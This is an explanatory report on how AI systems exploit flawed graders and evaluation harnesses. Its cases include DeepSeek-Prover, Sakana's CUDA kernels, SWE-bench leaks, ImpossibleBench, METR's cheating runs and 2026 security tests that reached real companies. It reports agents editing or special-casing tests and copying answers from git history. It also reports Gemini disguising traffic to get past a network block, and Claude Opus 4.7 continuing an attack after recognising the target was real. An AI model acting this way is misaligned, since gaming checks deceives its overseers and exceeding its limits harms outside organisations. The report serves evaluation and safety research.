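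Andy Jiang (2025) posted about the new record on 30 April in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out that both of the smaller model's example proofs in the paper's appendix relied on a command called `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance.

People use `apply?` while still working on a proof, to search Lean's library for a result that would complete the current step. If it finds none, it lists partial suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns the user about any theorem that contains `sorry`.

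Posters on the thread suspected a badly translated problem, a mistake in the appendix, a fault in the REPL (a program that passes proofs to Lean and collects its replies), or so many suggestions that they hid the warning. Thomas Zhu at first blamed the REPL and thought the odd use of types was a coincidence. He then reproduced the missing warning without the REPL in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and withdrew much of what he had said.

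In a separate thread, Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the fault through Lean's source code:

1. The proof uses something like `Cardinal.toNat`, which leaves a "universe level" unspecified. Lean sorts its types into levels to avoid logical paradoxes, and it should reject this proof with an error message.
2. `apply?` fails to complete a step and inserts a special form of `sorry`, which marks places where Lean has already reported an error. In version 4.9.0 `apply?` inserted it without reporting one.
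3. The message about the universe level contains this special `sorry`, so Lean discards the message.
4. The error still halts processing. Lean never adds the theorem to its environment (the stored definitions and theorems), never passes it to the kernel, and never reaches the point where it would warn about `sorry`.

The user sees no error, even if the theorem is obviously false. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, called this a bad user-interface bug but not a soundness bug, which would let Lean establish something false. Lean had not stored the false theorem, so nobody could build on it.

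DeepSeek's grader apparently treated the absence of warnings from Lean as success. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, wrote that its checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one probably did too. This is an implementation bug because the written objective was a verified proof, but the code rewarded any proof that produced no warnings. The bug combined a fault in Lean with a bad assumption in the grader.

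Posters disagreed about which of these mattered more. Morrison and Patrick Massot thought that anyone building an AI system should confirm that the kernel had accepted the theorem. Jason Rute replied that most of the usual checks would have missed the problem and that Lean needed better tools for the purpose. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, set out what each check would have done:

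| Check | Result for the false proofs |
|---|---|
| Building the file in the ordinary way | Passes |
| lean4checker, which runs stored theorems through the kernel again | Passes, because there is no stored theorem to examine |
| Asking Lean which axioms the theorem uses | Fails, because Lean does not recognise the theorem |
| A university autograder for Lean homework | Fails, because the theorem is missing |

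Lean 4.13.0 had already fixed this form of the bug, and Lean had reached version 4.18.0 when DeepSeek published. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) dates the bug to versions before 4.20.0, which fits Zhu's discovery that a related form survived until then. DeepSeek had kept the testing environment of its previous prover. Xin had seen no `apply?` in that prover's proofs, so it seems the weakness was already there but the previous prover had not exploited it.

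### How the scores changed

The record of 49 PutnamBench proofs largely held up. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran all 49 through SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submitted theorem with the original statement and rechecks it with the kernel. He reported on 3 June that every proof had passed. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, passing on a suggestion that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense", but this was true only of the two published examples.

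He did find two problems whose Lean translations were much easier than the originals. Correcting these translations, not the `apply?` bug, lowered DeepSeek's score from 49 to 47 out of 657. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a later prover, uses 47 as the record to beat.

The claim of 13 extra problems held up much less well. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes software for proof search, reports that both published examples are invalid and suggests that the smaller model beat the larger one because it had learned to exploit `apply?`. DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025, and according to posters on Jiang's thread, the revision acknowledges that the smaller model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It is unclear how many of the 13 were genuine, so the total of 62 has no firm support.

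| Result | As first reported | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, larger model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 |
| PutnamBench, extra problems from the smaller model | 13 | Unknown, at least two invalid |
| miniF2F, test half | 217 of 244 | 217 of 244 |
| miniF2F, validation half | 222 of 244 | 221 of 244 |

miniF2F is a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems. Its one false proof used `apply?` to skip the hard step, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. A poster suspected that the larger model had written it, since the paper's table of that model's results lost one problem in the revision. But the details in the first version make this less likely. Ren and colleagues counted 220 validation problems as solved during an earlier stage of training, in which a 7-billion-parameter prover handled the individual steps. The larger model added only two, and both were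 in a different category.

False proofs that passed in that earlier stage could also have taught the trick, because passing proofs became training examples, including for the smaller model's non-reasoning mode. The larger model trained on proofs from the same stage but apparently didn't pick up the habit, so imitation is probably not the whole explanation.

### Sakana's faster GPU code

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to turn operations written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia graphics processors. The system then used an evolutionary search to find faster versions. The technology site Hackster reported the company's claim in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The paper accompanying the announcement, by Robert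 Tjarko Lange and colleagues, described the archive of kernels as "verified".

Sakana released the kernels, so outsiders could run them. One user found a threefold slowdown in one of them, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a repost of a news report. If Sakana had credited that kernel with a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, its measurement was wrong by a factor of 30 to 300. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed a subtle error in Sakana's code. He added that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results, which should have made the company "stop and think".

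On 21 February 2025, Sakana published a postmortem saying that its system had found a way to "cheat". According to a description quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 401* (2025), the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana wrote that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, strengthened its tests and promised to revise the paper and its results.

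Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana used, describes a similar memory exploit. The evaluation first runs the PyTorch version to get the correct answer, which stays in memory. It then runs the new kernel, which does nothing. Because the evaluation reads the kernel's output from the same region of memory, it finds the answer that PyTorch left there, and the empty kernel passes the test. If the empty kernel runs in a hundredth of the time PyTorch takes, it appears to be 100 times faster.

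Beyer called the problem a bug and Sakana called it reward hacking, and both descriptions fit. The bug let useless kernels pass, and the search for faster kernels put them among the best results because a program that does no work is faster than almost any program that does the job.

### Finding a fault without understanding it

Neither system needed to know that its grader was faulty. The language model in Sakana's search only had to write a kernel that produced no output, which could easily happen by mistake. The search would then have ranked that kernel above the working ones because it was faster. Selection for speed is enough to explain this, without the intention that "cheating" suggests.

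DeepSeek's models had to combine `apply?` with an unspecified universe level, which was harder to hit on by chance, but they made a great many attempts. In each round of reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs of each theorem and reinforced them according to how their rewards compared. If all 32 passed, training favoured none of them, but if 31 failed and one passed through the bug, the average reward was about 0.03, so training strongly favoured the false proof. The bug therefore affected training most on hard theorems, where valid proofs were rare.

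Testing with many attempts per problem made the fault more visible. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's attempts at a problem is a false proof that the checker accepts. The model then has a 3 percent chance of being wrongly credited with a solution in 32 attempts, and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. This would help explain why the smaller model's score without reasoning doubled between 32 and 1,024 attempts, while its score with reasoning rose only from 9 to 11.

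On Jiang's thread, Auguste Poiroux speculated that the model had learned to use `apply?` to bury error messages under suggestions. That would have looked more like deliberate concealment, but Zhu's explanation does not require any burying. His minimal example produced only 23 suggestions, and Lean discarded the error message before anyone could see it. Zhu came to think that the model had discovered and exploited the bug, since it used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". This is fair if "discovered" means that training reinforced a combination that worked.

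The model's reasoning would be useful evidence, but the model used the trick in the mode where it wrote none. Testing it on easy problems might help. If it used `apply?` even where it could write a short, valid proof, the trick would look like a habit rather than a last resort. But if it used the trick only on hard problems, it might just have learned which theorems it could not otherwise prove.

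### Newer faults and stricter checks

After the DeepSeek case, *LeanTree* banned `apply?` by default. The Lean community also released comparator, a tool that checks proofs against a short list of accepted axioms and rejects some risky commands. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available check for the training reward as well as for published scores. A poster on Rute's thread argued that stricter checking slows training, but that this is better than finding an exploit after using the computing power.

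*NanoProof* (2026) describes an open theorem prover that was affected by a related fault. Its researchers used the REPL's tactic mode, which runs a proof one step at a time. An older version of this mode did not have the kernel check what each step filled in, and it accepted 12 false proofs from the prover on the validation half of miniF2F. If each was for a different problem, they would have added about 5 percentage points to the prover's score, far more than DeepSeek's one false proof. Poiroux had suspected bugs in this mode when he first saw DeepSeek's proofs. The REPL now checks the whole proof after each step, and the researchers also verify every finished proof directly in Lean.

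Faults also turned up in Lean's kernel, which the 2025 discussions had treated as sound. According to Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.32.1, Patrick Hulin found one with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted, and the fault did not affect comparator.

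A more serious case followed within days, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July 2026. The conjecture is a famous open problem about repeatedly halving or tripling whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plainly false statement, and the Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of his report. skybrian quotes the team's account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

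According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, this bug worked even against comparator. It did not affect nanoda, a separately written checker, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Running two checkers makes an accidental false proof much less likely to pass, but it offers less protection against someone who studies both.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published another false proof in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The proof exploited a fault in a function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel, and Lean 4.33.1 displayed it as correct. The researchers had found the fault while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The people who published the Collatz and Fermat proofs knew they were false and wanted to expose the faults. A prover in training could in principle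 benefit from the same faults, but it would be much less likely to stumble on a program built to deceive the kernel than on `apply?`.

Even a bug-free kernel checks only the statement it is given. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants, and automated checks confirmed 398 faults, such as false theorems and theorems with contradictory assumptions. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 when both are natural numbers, so a translation into Lean can change a problem's meaning without anyone noticing.

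One benchmark problem assumed that a repeating sequence had no period shorter than N. But the Lean version also counted zero as a period, and every sequence repeats after a shift of zero, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them. DeepSeek's revised paper apparently describes its model exploiting the same problem. The proof was valid and the checker worked, so the fix was to correct the translation into Lean.

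*ProofGate*, an audit of published proofs, separately measures three things that a single pass rate combines: whether a proof holds, whether the Lean statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem is trivially true.

Checks on GPU code have become stricter too. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA kernels. Its developers found that the model could trick the evaluation or copy the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel, so they added rules to reject such answers. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tests for the problem more generally. The researchers let agents improve GPU kernels and algorithms using one set of measurements, then scored the results on real tasks that the agents could not see. They analysed thousands of attempts by three frontier models. If the visible score rises and the hidden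 one does not, the improvement is false, but someone still has to read the code to tell whether the cause was a bug in the evaluation or a poorly chosen measurement.

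## Coding agents and faulty test suites

Most scores for coding agents (language models that can read files, edit them and run commands) depend on test suites. Lean at least checks every step of a proof, but a test suite only runs a program on a few examples and compares the results with the expected ones. It can therefore reject a good program that does something unexpected or pass a bad one that gets the examples right.

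### What a pass or a failure can mean

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that many later ones imitate, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task begins with an issue, a user's report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later addressed. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark scores an agent's patch. The patch must pass every test in two groups, neither of which the agent sees. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and passed once the developers had fixed it. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and check whether the patch breaks something else.

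*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Tests from real projects often don't meet this standard because developers write them to check a fix they have already seen.

One SWE-bench task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, and the tests import it by name. A correct patch that gives the function any other name fails with an import error.

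A pass is no easier to interpret. The tests may have missed a fault in the patch, the agent may have obtained the answer instead of solving the problem, or the patch may do what the tests check and still be poor work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of projects in the benchmark review agents' patches, and concluded that maintainers would not accept many of the patches that pass.

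### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaner set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were still faulty.

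OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent) had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the original fix, as in the `get_annotation` case. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

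Those 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them, a perfect agent would score 83.6 percent, and the best agent was already within three points of that. The share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 tended to fail. The audit would mostly have missed tests that are too lenient.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not require. The model's written reasoning included the correct detail that such a parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some original fixes or the exact wording of some descriptions. Passing from memory involves no trick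 at test time, but it shows little about whether the agent could fix a new fault.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder tasks from more varied projects. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

This second audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, agents with access to the code investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final judgement, and this found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of all 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1 percent). The engineers formed their own view first but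 could then consult the filter's analysis, so the two counts are not fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

OpenAI ran both audits itself, and neither post reports a recheck by another organisation. The company also competes on these benchmarks, so it has some interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures. But it had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only five months before the July audit, which made that advice look bad.

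### What a second review found

Dan and colleagues provide a partial check on the July audit. They work for Scale AI and Reflection AI, and they had an interest in saving SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI maintains it. They still repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Those 480 tasks can't all be counted as broken in OpenAI's sense, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that run the grading.

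The engineers' repairs give better evidence than a reviewer's opinion because they show what happens when only the task changes. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to keep the names as they were if an application's name was unreadable, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the correct answer in the hidden test was "Sample". No agent had solved the task. After the engineers added a sentence about removing the ending, all five systems they tried solved it. Before the team accepted a repair, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to pass the hidden tests using the new instructions.

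Other failures came from the grading software. When a correct patch edited the same data file as the hidden tests, the software could not install the tests and marked the patch as a failure. This implementation bug in the grader caused 44 failed runs across two models, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have blamed the models.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the revised set of 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues point out that each task has been solved by at least one system, so none is impossible, but this is weaker evidence about whether the tests are strict enough. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 of the revised tasks and found 23 that were wrong or hackable, all of which now have fixes.

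The same audit examined 5,016 attempts from SWE-smith, a collection that people use to train coding models, and confirmed 324 wrong fixes. In a benchmark, a lenient test makes a model look better than it is, but in training it also teaches the model that a wrong fix is correct.

### Reading the fix in the project's history

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro were oddly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. The engineers in OpenAI's audit counted 249, and the main problem with about 69 of these was that the tests were too lenient. If no agent could pass the other 180, the highest possible score would be about 75 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed at least 36 tasks whose tests or instructions should have made it fail. Lucky guesses and memorization might explain some of these passes, but agents had also found a way to look up the answers.

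SWE-bench gave agents a copy of a project from just before the developers' fix. In September 2025, a public report on the benchmark's GitHub page showed that the copy still contained later commits, which are changes recorded with the tool Git. An agent could list them with an ordinary Git command, find the fix and copy it. The maintainers had written code to hide the future commits, but it did not hide them all. They patched it and said that the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, though they had searched old runs only quickly.

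The same leak later turned up in SWE-Bench Pro. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, found that all four agentic benchmarks it used could leak answers through the project's history or a web search.

There is a fairly strong case for calling this a leaky environment. Engineers normally read a project's history to find out why code behaves as it does, and one who found a colleague's finished fix on another branch would be foolish to write a new one. One agent, working on the testing tool pytest, wrote openly that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it should apply the same fix. The designers meant to hide the project's later changes but their software failed to, so the leak is an implementation bug in the benchmark.

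But the agent had been asked to fix the fault, and copying the answer defeats the purpose of the test. An agent that used the answers only because they were available should also have stopped once they were gone. Dan and colleagues removed the future commits and cut off the network, and some agents then tried other ways to pass. Gemini disguised a request to a software archive as traffic to the model's own server, the only connection allowed. Gemini, Opus 5 and a model called Inkling forged pieces of outside software that they could not download. The forgeries passed when the tests ran in the agent's own workspace and failed when the team applied the patch to a fresh copy.

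A forged library could be an innocent stand-in, like one a programmer without an internet connection might write to get the code running. The disguised request is much harder to explain as innocent, because the disguise was useful only for getting past the block.

The same run can involve both an implementation bug and specification gaming. Removing the future commits makes the score more accurate, but doesn't change an agent's tendency to look for answers elsewhere. Cursor, which makes a code editor, replaces the project's history with a single commit while the agent works and blocks most of the internet. It says it prefers tasks from private projects, where agents can use their tools normally because the answers are not public.

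Knowing that an agent copied still doesn't show that it couldn't have solved the task. Before the network was closed, one frontier model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, 237 of those passes held up. Counting all 351 as failures would have been unfair to the model, and counting them all as successes would have added 114 passes, or almost 16 points, that it could not repeat. (Some of the 237 may rest on memory, which blocking the network does nothing about.)

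Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark that blocked leaks. After the repair, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Ordinary variation between runs should have produced a more even split, so most of the 186 passes probably depended on the leaks.

### Tests that no honest patch can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the ambiguity of a pass by using deliberately wrong tests. It takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and uses Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected f(2) to equal 4 is changed to expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5.

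The researchers told agents to follow the description and not to modify the tests. The strictest prompt also told them to stop if they found a faulty test. Unlike in the original benchmarks, agents could read and edit the tests. They had up to 10 attempts with feedback. An agent that follows its instructions should score zero.

To make sure that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the researchers ran each altered suite on the developers' original fix and on an empty patch, and threw out any task that either one passed. This left 349 tasks, each in both versions. They also made two versions of each of 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, but had no standard solutions to check those against.

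GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called a function so that the same input could produce two different outputs. GPT-5 once created a type of object that compared as equal to any string.

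These numbers were very sensitive to the set-up, as GPT-5's results on the conflicting tasks show:

| Tasks | Change to the set-up | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | 92% | 1% |
| SWE-bench | Looser prompt instead of a strict one | 54% | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Option to stop and ask for a human | 54% | 9% |

The loosest prompt told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which is impossible, so an agent that passed the tests may have chosen the wrong instruction rather than cheated. The strict prompt removed this ambiguity, and GPT-5 still passed more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

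Even with these precautions, a few passes may not be cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the agents that still passed seemed to have written unusually general code that happened to satisfy the altered test. In another case, Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated option names. It kept preferring an old name, as the altered test required, and said this was for backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

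Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original benchmark, because agents learn from running them. Making the tests read-only kept most of the benefit of running them and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognised the tests.

ImpossibleBench measures what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, so GPT-5's 76 percent cheating rate on it does not mean that 76 percent of its passes on ordinary tasks come from cheating. Agents cheated more on altered versions of tasks that were originally easy than on altered versions of hard ones.

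The most recent comparison of current models uses a different test, so its rates aren't comparable to those for GPT-5. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reported results from CheatBench, the non-profit Center for AI Safety's benchmark for how often models take shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent. Gemini and DeepSeek models had rates of 75 percent, and Grok 78 percent. Mantas Mazeika, who helped develop the benchmark, said that instructions like "Do your own work" sometimes help, which fits what Zhong and colleagues found with their prompts.

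### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to get a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

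METR was trying to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide how to score them.

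METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the gap can get so large. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of one-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 45 runs out of 100, fails in 25 and cheats its way to a pass in 30. A common form of the curve is

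ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in hours, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The horizon is the length at which p is one half, which works out as 2 to the power of a/b. The 30 runs change b, the steepness of the curve:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks (example) | Horizon (example) | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
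|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 45% | 13 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out | 64% | 44 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Successes | 75% | 256 hours | Over 270 hours |

The ranges in brackets are METR's 95 percent confidence intervals. In the example, the model never attempts a task longer than 16 hours. If it still succeeds more than half the time at that length, the horizon has to be extrapolated from the curve, and a slightly flatter curve reaches 50 percent much later. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

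Each of the three treatments can bias the results. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, although the model that copied from GitHub could repeat two thirds of its passes without copying. Counting it as a success credits the model with skill at the task when it may only have broken the test. Leaving out cheating runs removed all the data from several of METR's most informative long tasks. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task would test whether the model can solve it honestly, but this requires repairing each task.

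The model looks very different depending on which of the three numbers one reads. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and less impressive than Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

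The problem seems to be growing. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that METR estimated 5.7 hours for the earlier GPT-5.4, or 13 hours with the tricks counted. Counting the tricks a little more than doubled the estimate for GPT-5.4, but multiplied it by about 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Smith's article is an AI-generated news summary, so it is a weak source.

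Results depend on how cheating is defined as well as how it is scored. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried it out and the commands make its purpose clear. An agent's written reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because models differ widely in how much of it they reveal. The benchmark allows reuse of public code and does not count 11 borderline cases as exploit attempts, including one in which an agent took measurements during development with an edited copy of a checker. METR words its definition differently, so the same run could be a legitimate success under one definition and a failure under the other. With six runs per task and few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could shift a time horizon by hours.

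METR published updated measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks should make less of the curve guesswork, but people will still have to decide which passes to believe.

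## Security tests of 2026 that reached real systems

A model's score depends on how METR counts cheating runs. A similar judgement had larger consequences in the summer of 2026, when agents in security tests broke into real organisations' systems. The companies involved then had to explain how much of this came from a faulty test and how much from the model.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information (the flag) on another machine and the agent has to break in and find it. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with attacks, to measure what the model can do. The agent's task is to break in, so a break-in is not by itself evidence that anything is wrong with the model. It matters more what the instructions allowed, whether there is evidence in the logs that the agent thought its target was real, and whether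 it then stopped.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude models entered three organisations' systems. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers.

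The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | Runs | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
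| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was not |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the agent through the test.) It argues that the models had false information about where they were. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looks real is not clear evidence that an agent has left the simulation.

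That is a good defence of what the models did while they were mistaken, but not of what Opus 4.7 did afterwards. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later writes that the runs that continued did so because the model assumed this, which goes further than Anthropic's own description of the four runs. Even in those two runs, the model had noticed that the target was real and found a reason to carry on.

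Mythos 5 is a harder case. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for its secure connections and partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, though the organisations and the date were both real. When real machines began to install the software, it assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise.

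Anthropic does blame the model for some of this. Publishing the software took Mythos 5 so much effort that a human participant would probably have realised it was no longer an exercise. The company says this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed, and it plans more training to address it. Even a modest chance that the internet was real should have been enough reason to stop, since stopping would only have meant failing an exercise.

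Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that the comparison was not controlled. Each model faced a different scenario, and the research model came across an unusually clear clue, a machine in a cloud account that had nothing to do with the exercise. The model had already broken in by then.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how the models behave when they find a real target. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but in many of them it may never have looked outside the simulation. A more useful rate would count only the runs in which Claude reached a real system and had some sign that it was real. There seem to have been very few of those, and Claude carried on in most of them.

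Most of these details came only from Anthropic. The company planned a review by METR with access to all the transcripts, and said it would publish one transcript.

### Other models in Irregular's tests

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the testing firm Irregular says it normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real company, but it missed this one because the real company's website was not widely known. It reports that attacks on outside systems occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot among logs full of legitimate attacks.

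According to Irregular, the instructions gave the model both the target's name and the internal addresses where it should find the target, which makes the confusion over the name a little harder to excuse. A model that attacked the public website had therefore gone outside those addresses, although no rule forbade this. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after it had trouble reaching the simulated one, which may explain why.

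Irregular doesn't think the incident reveals anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in. This is a reasonable point about capability, but it has less bearing on behaviour, such as whether a model continues after recognising that the website is real.

The two companies also differ on how many faults there were. Irregular says that later disclosures all refer to the issue first made public on 30 July, and that it came from a single test scenario. Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The shared name explains only the first incident, but the models got out through the open internet connection in all three. The Record, a security news site, noted that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total.

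OpenAI's models encountered the same shared name. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a model had entered the real website and used login details it found there to operate the site. The company blamed the misconfiguration and said the model had mistaken the site for part of the simulation. As in Anthropic's tests, the model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access. But OpenAI published none of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the model ever doubted that the site was simulated.

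Even less information is available about Meta's case. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that Irregular's misconfiguration had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta was still investigating. Its statement attributed the incident to the set-up, but outsiders cannot check whether the model's conduct also played a part without the prompt or the logs.

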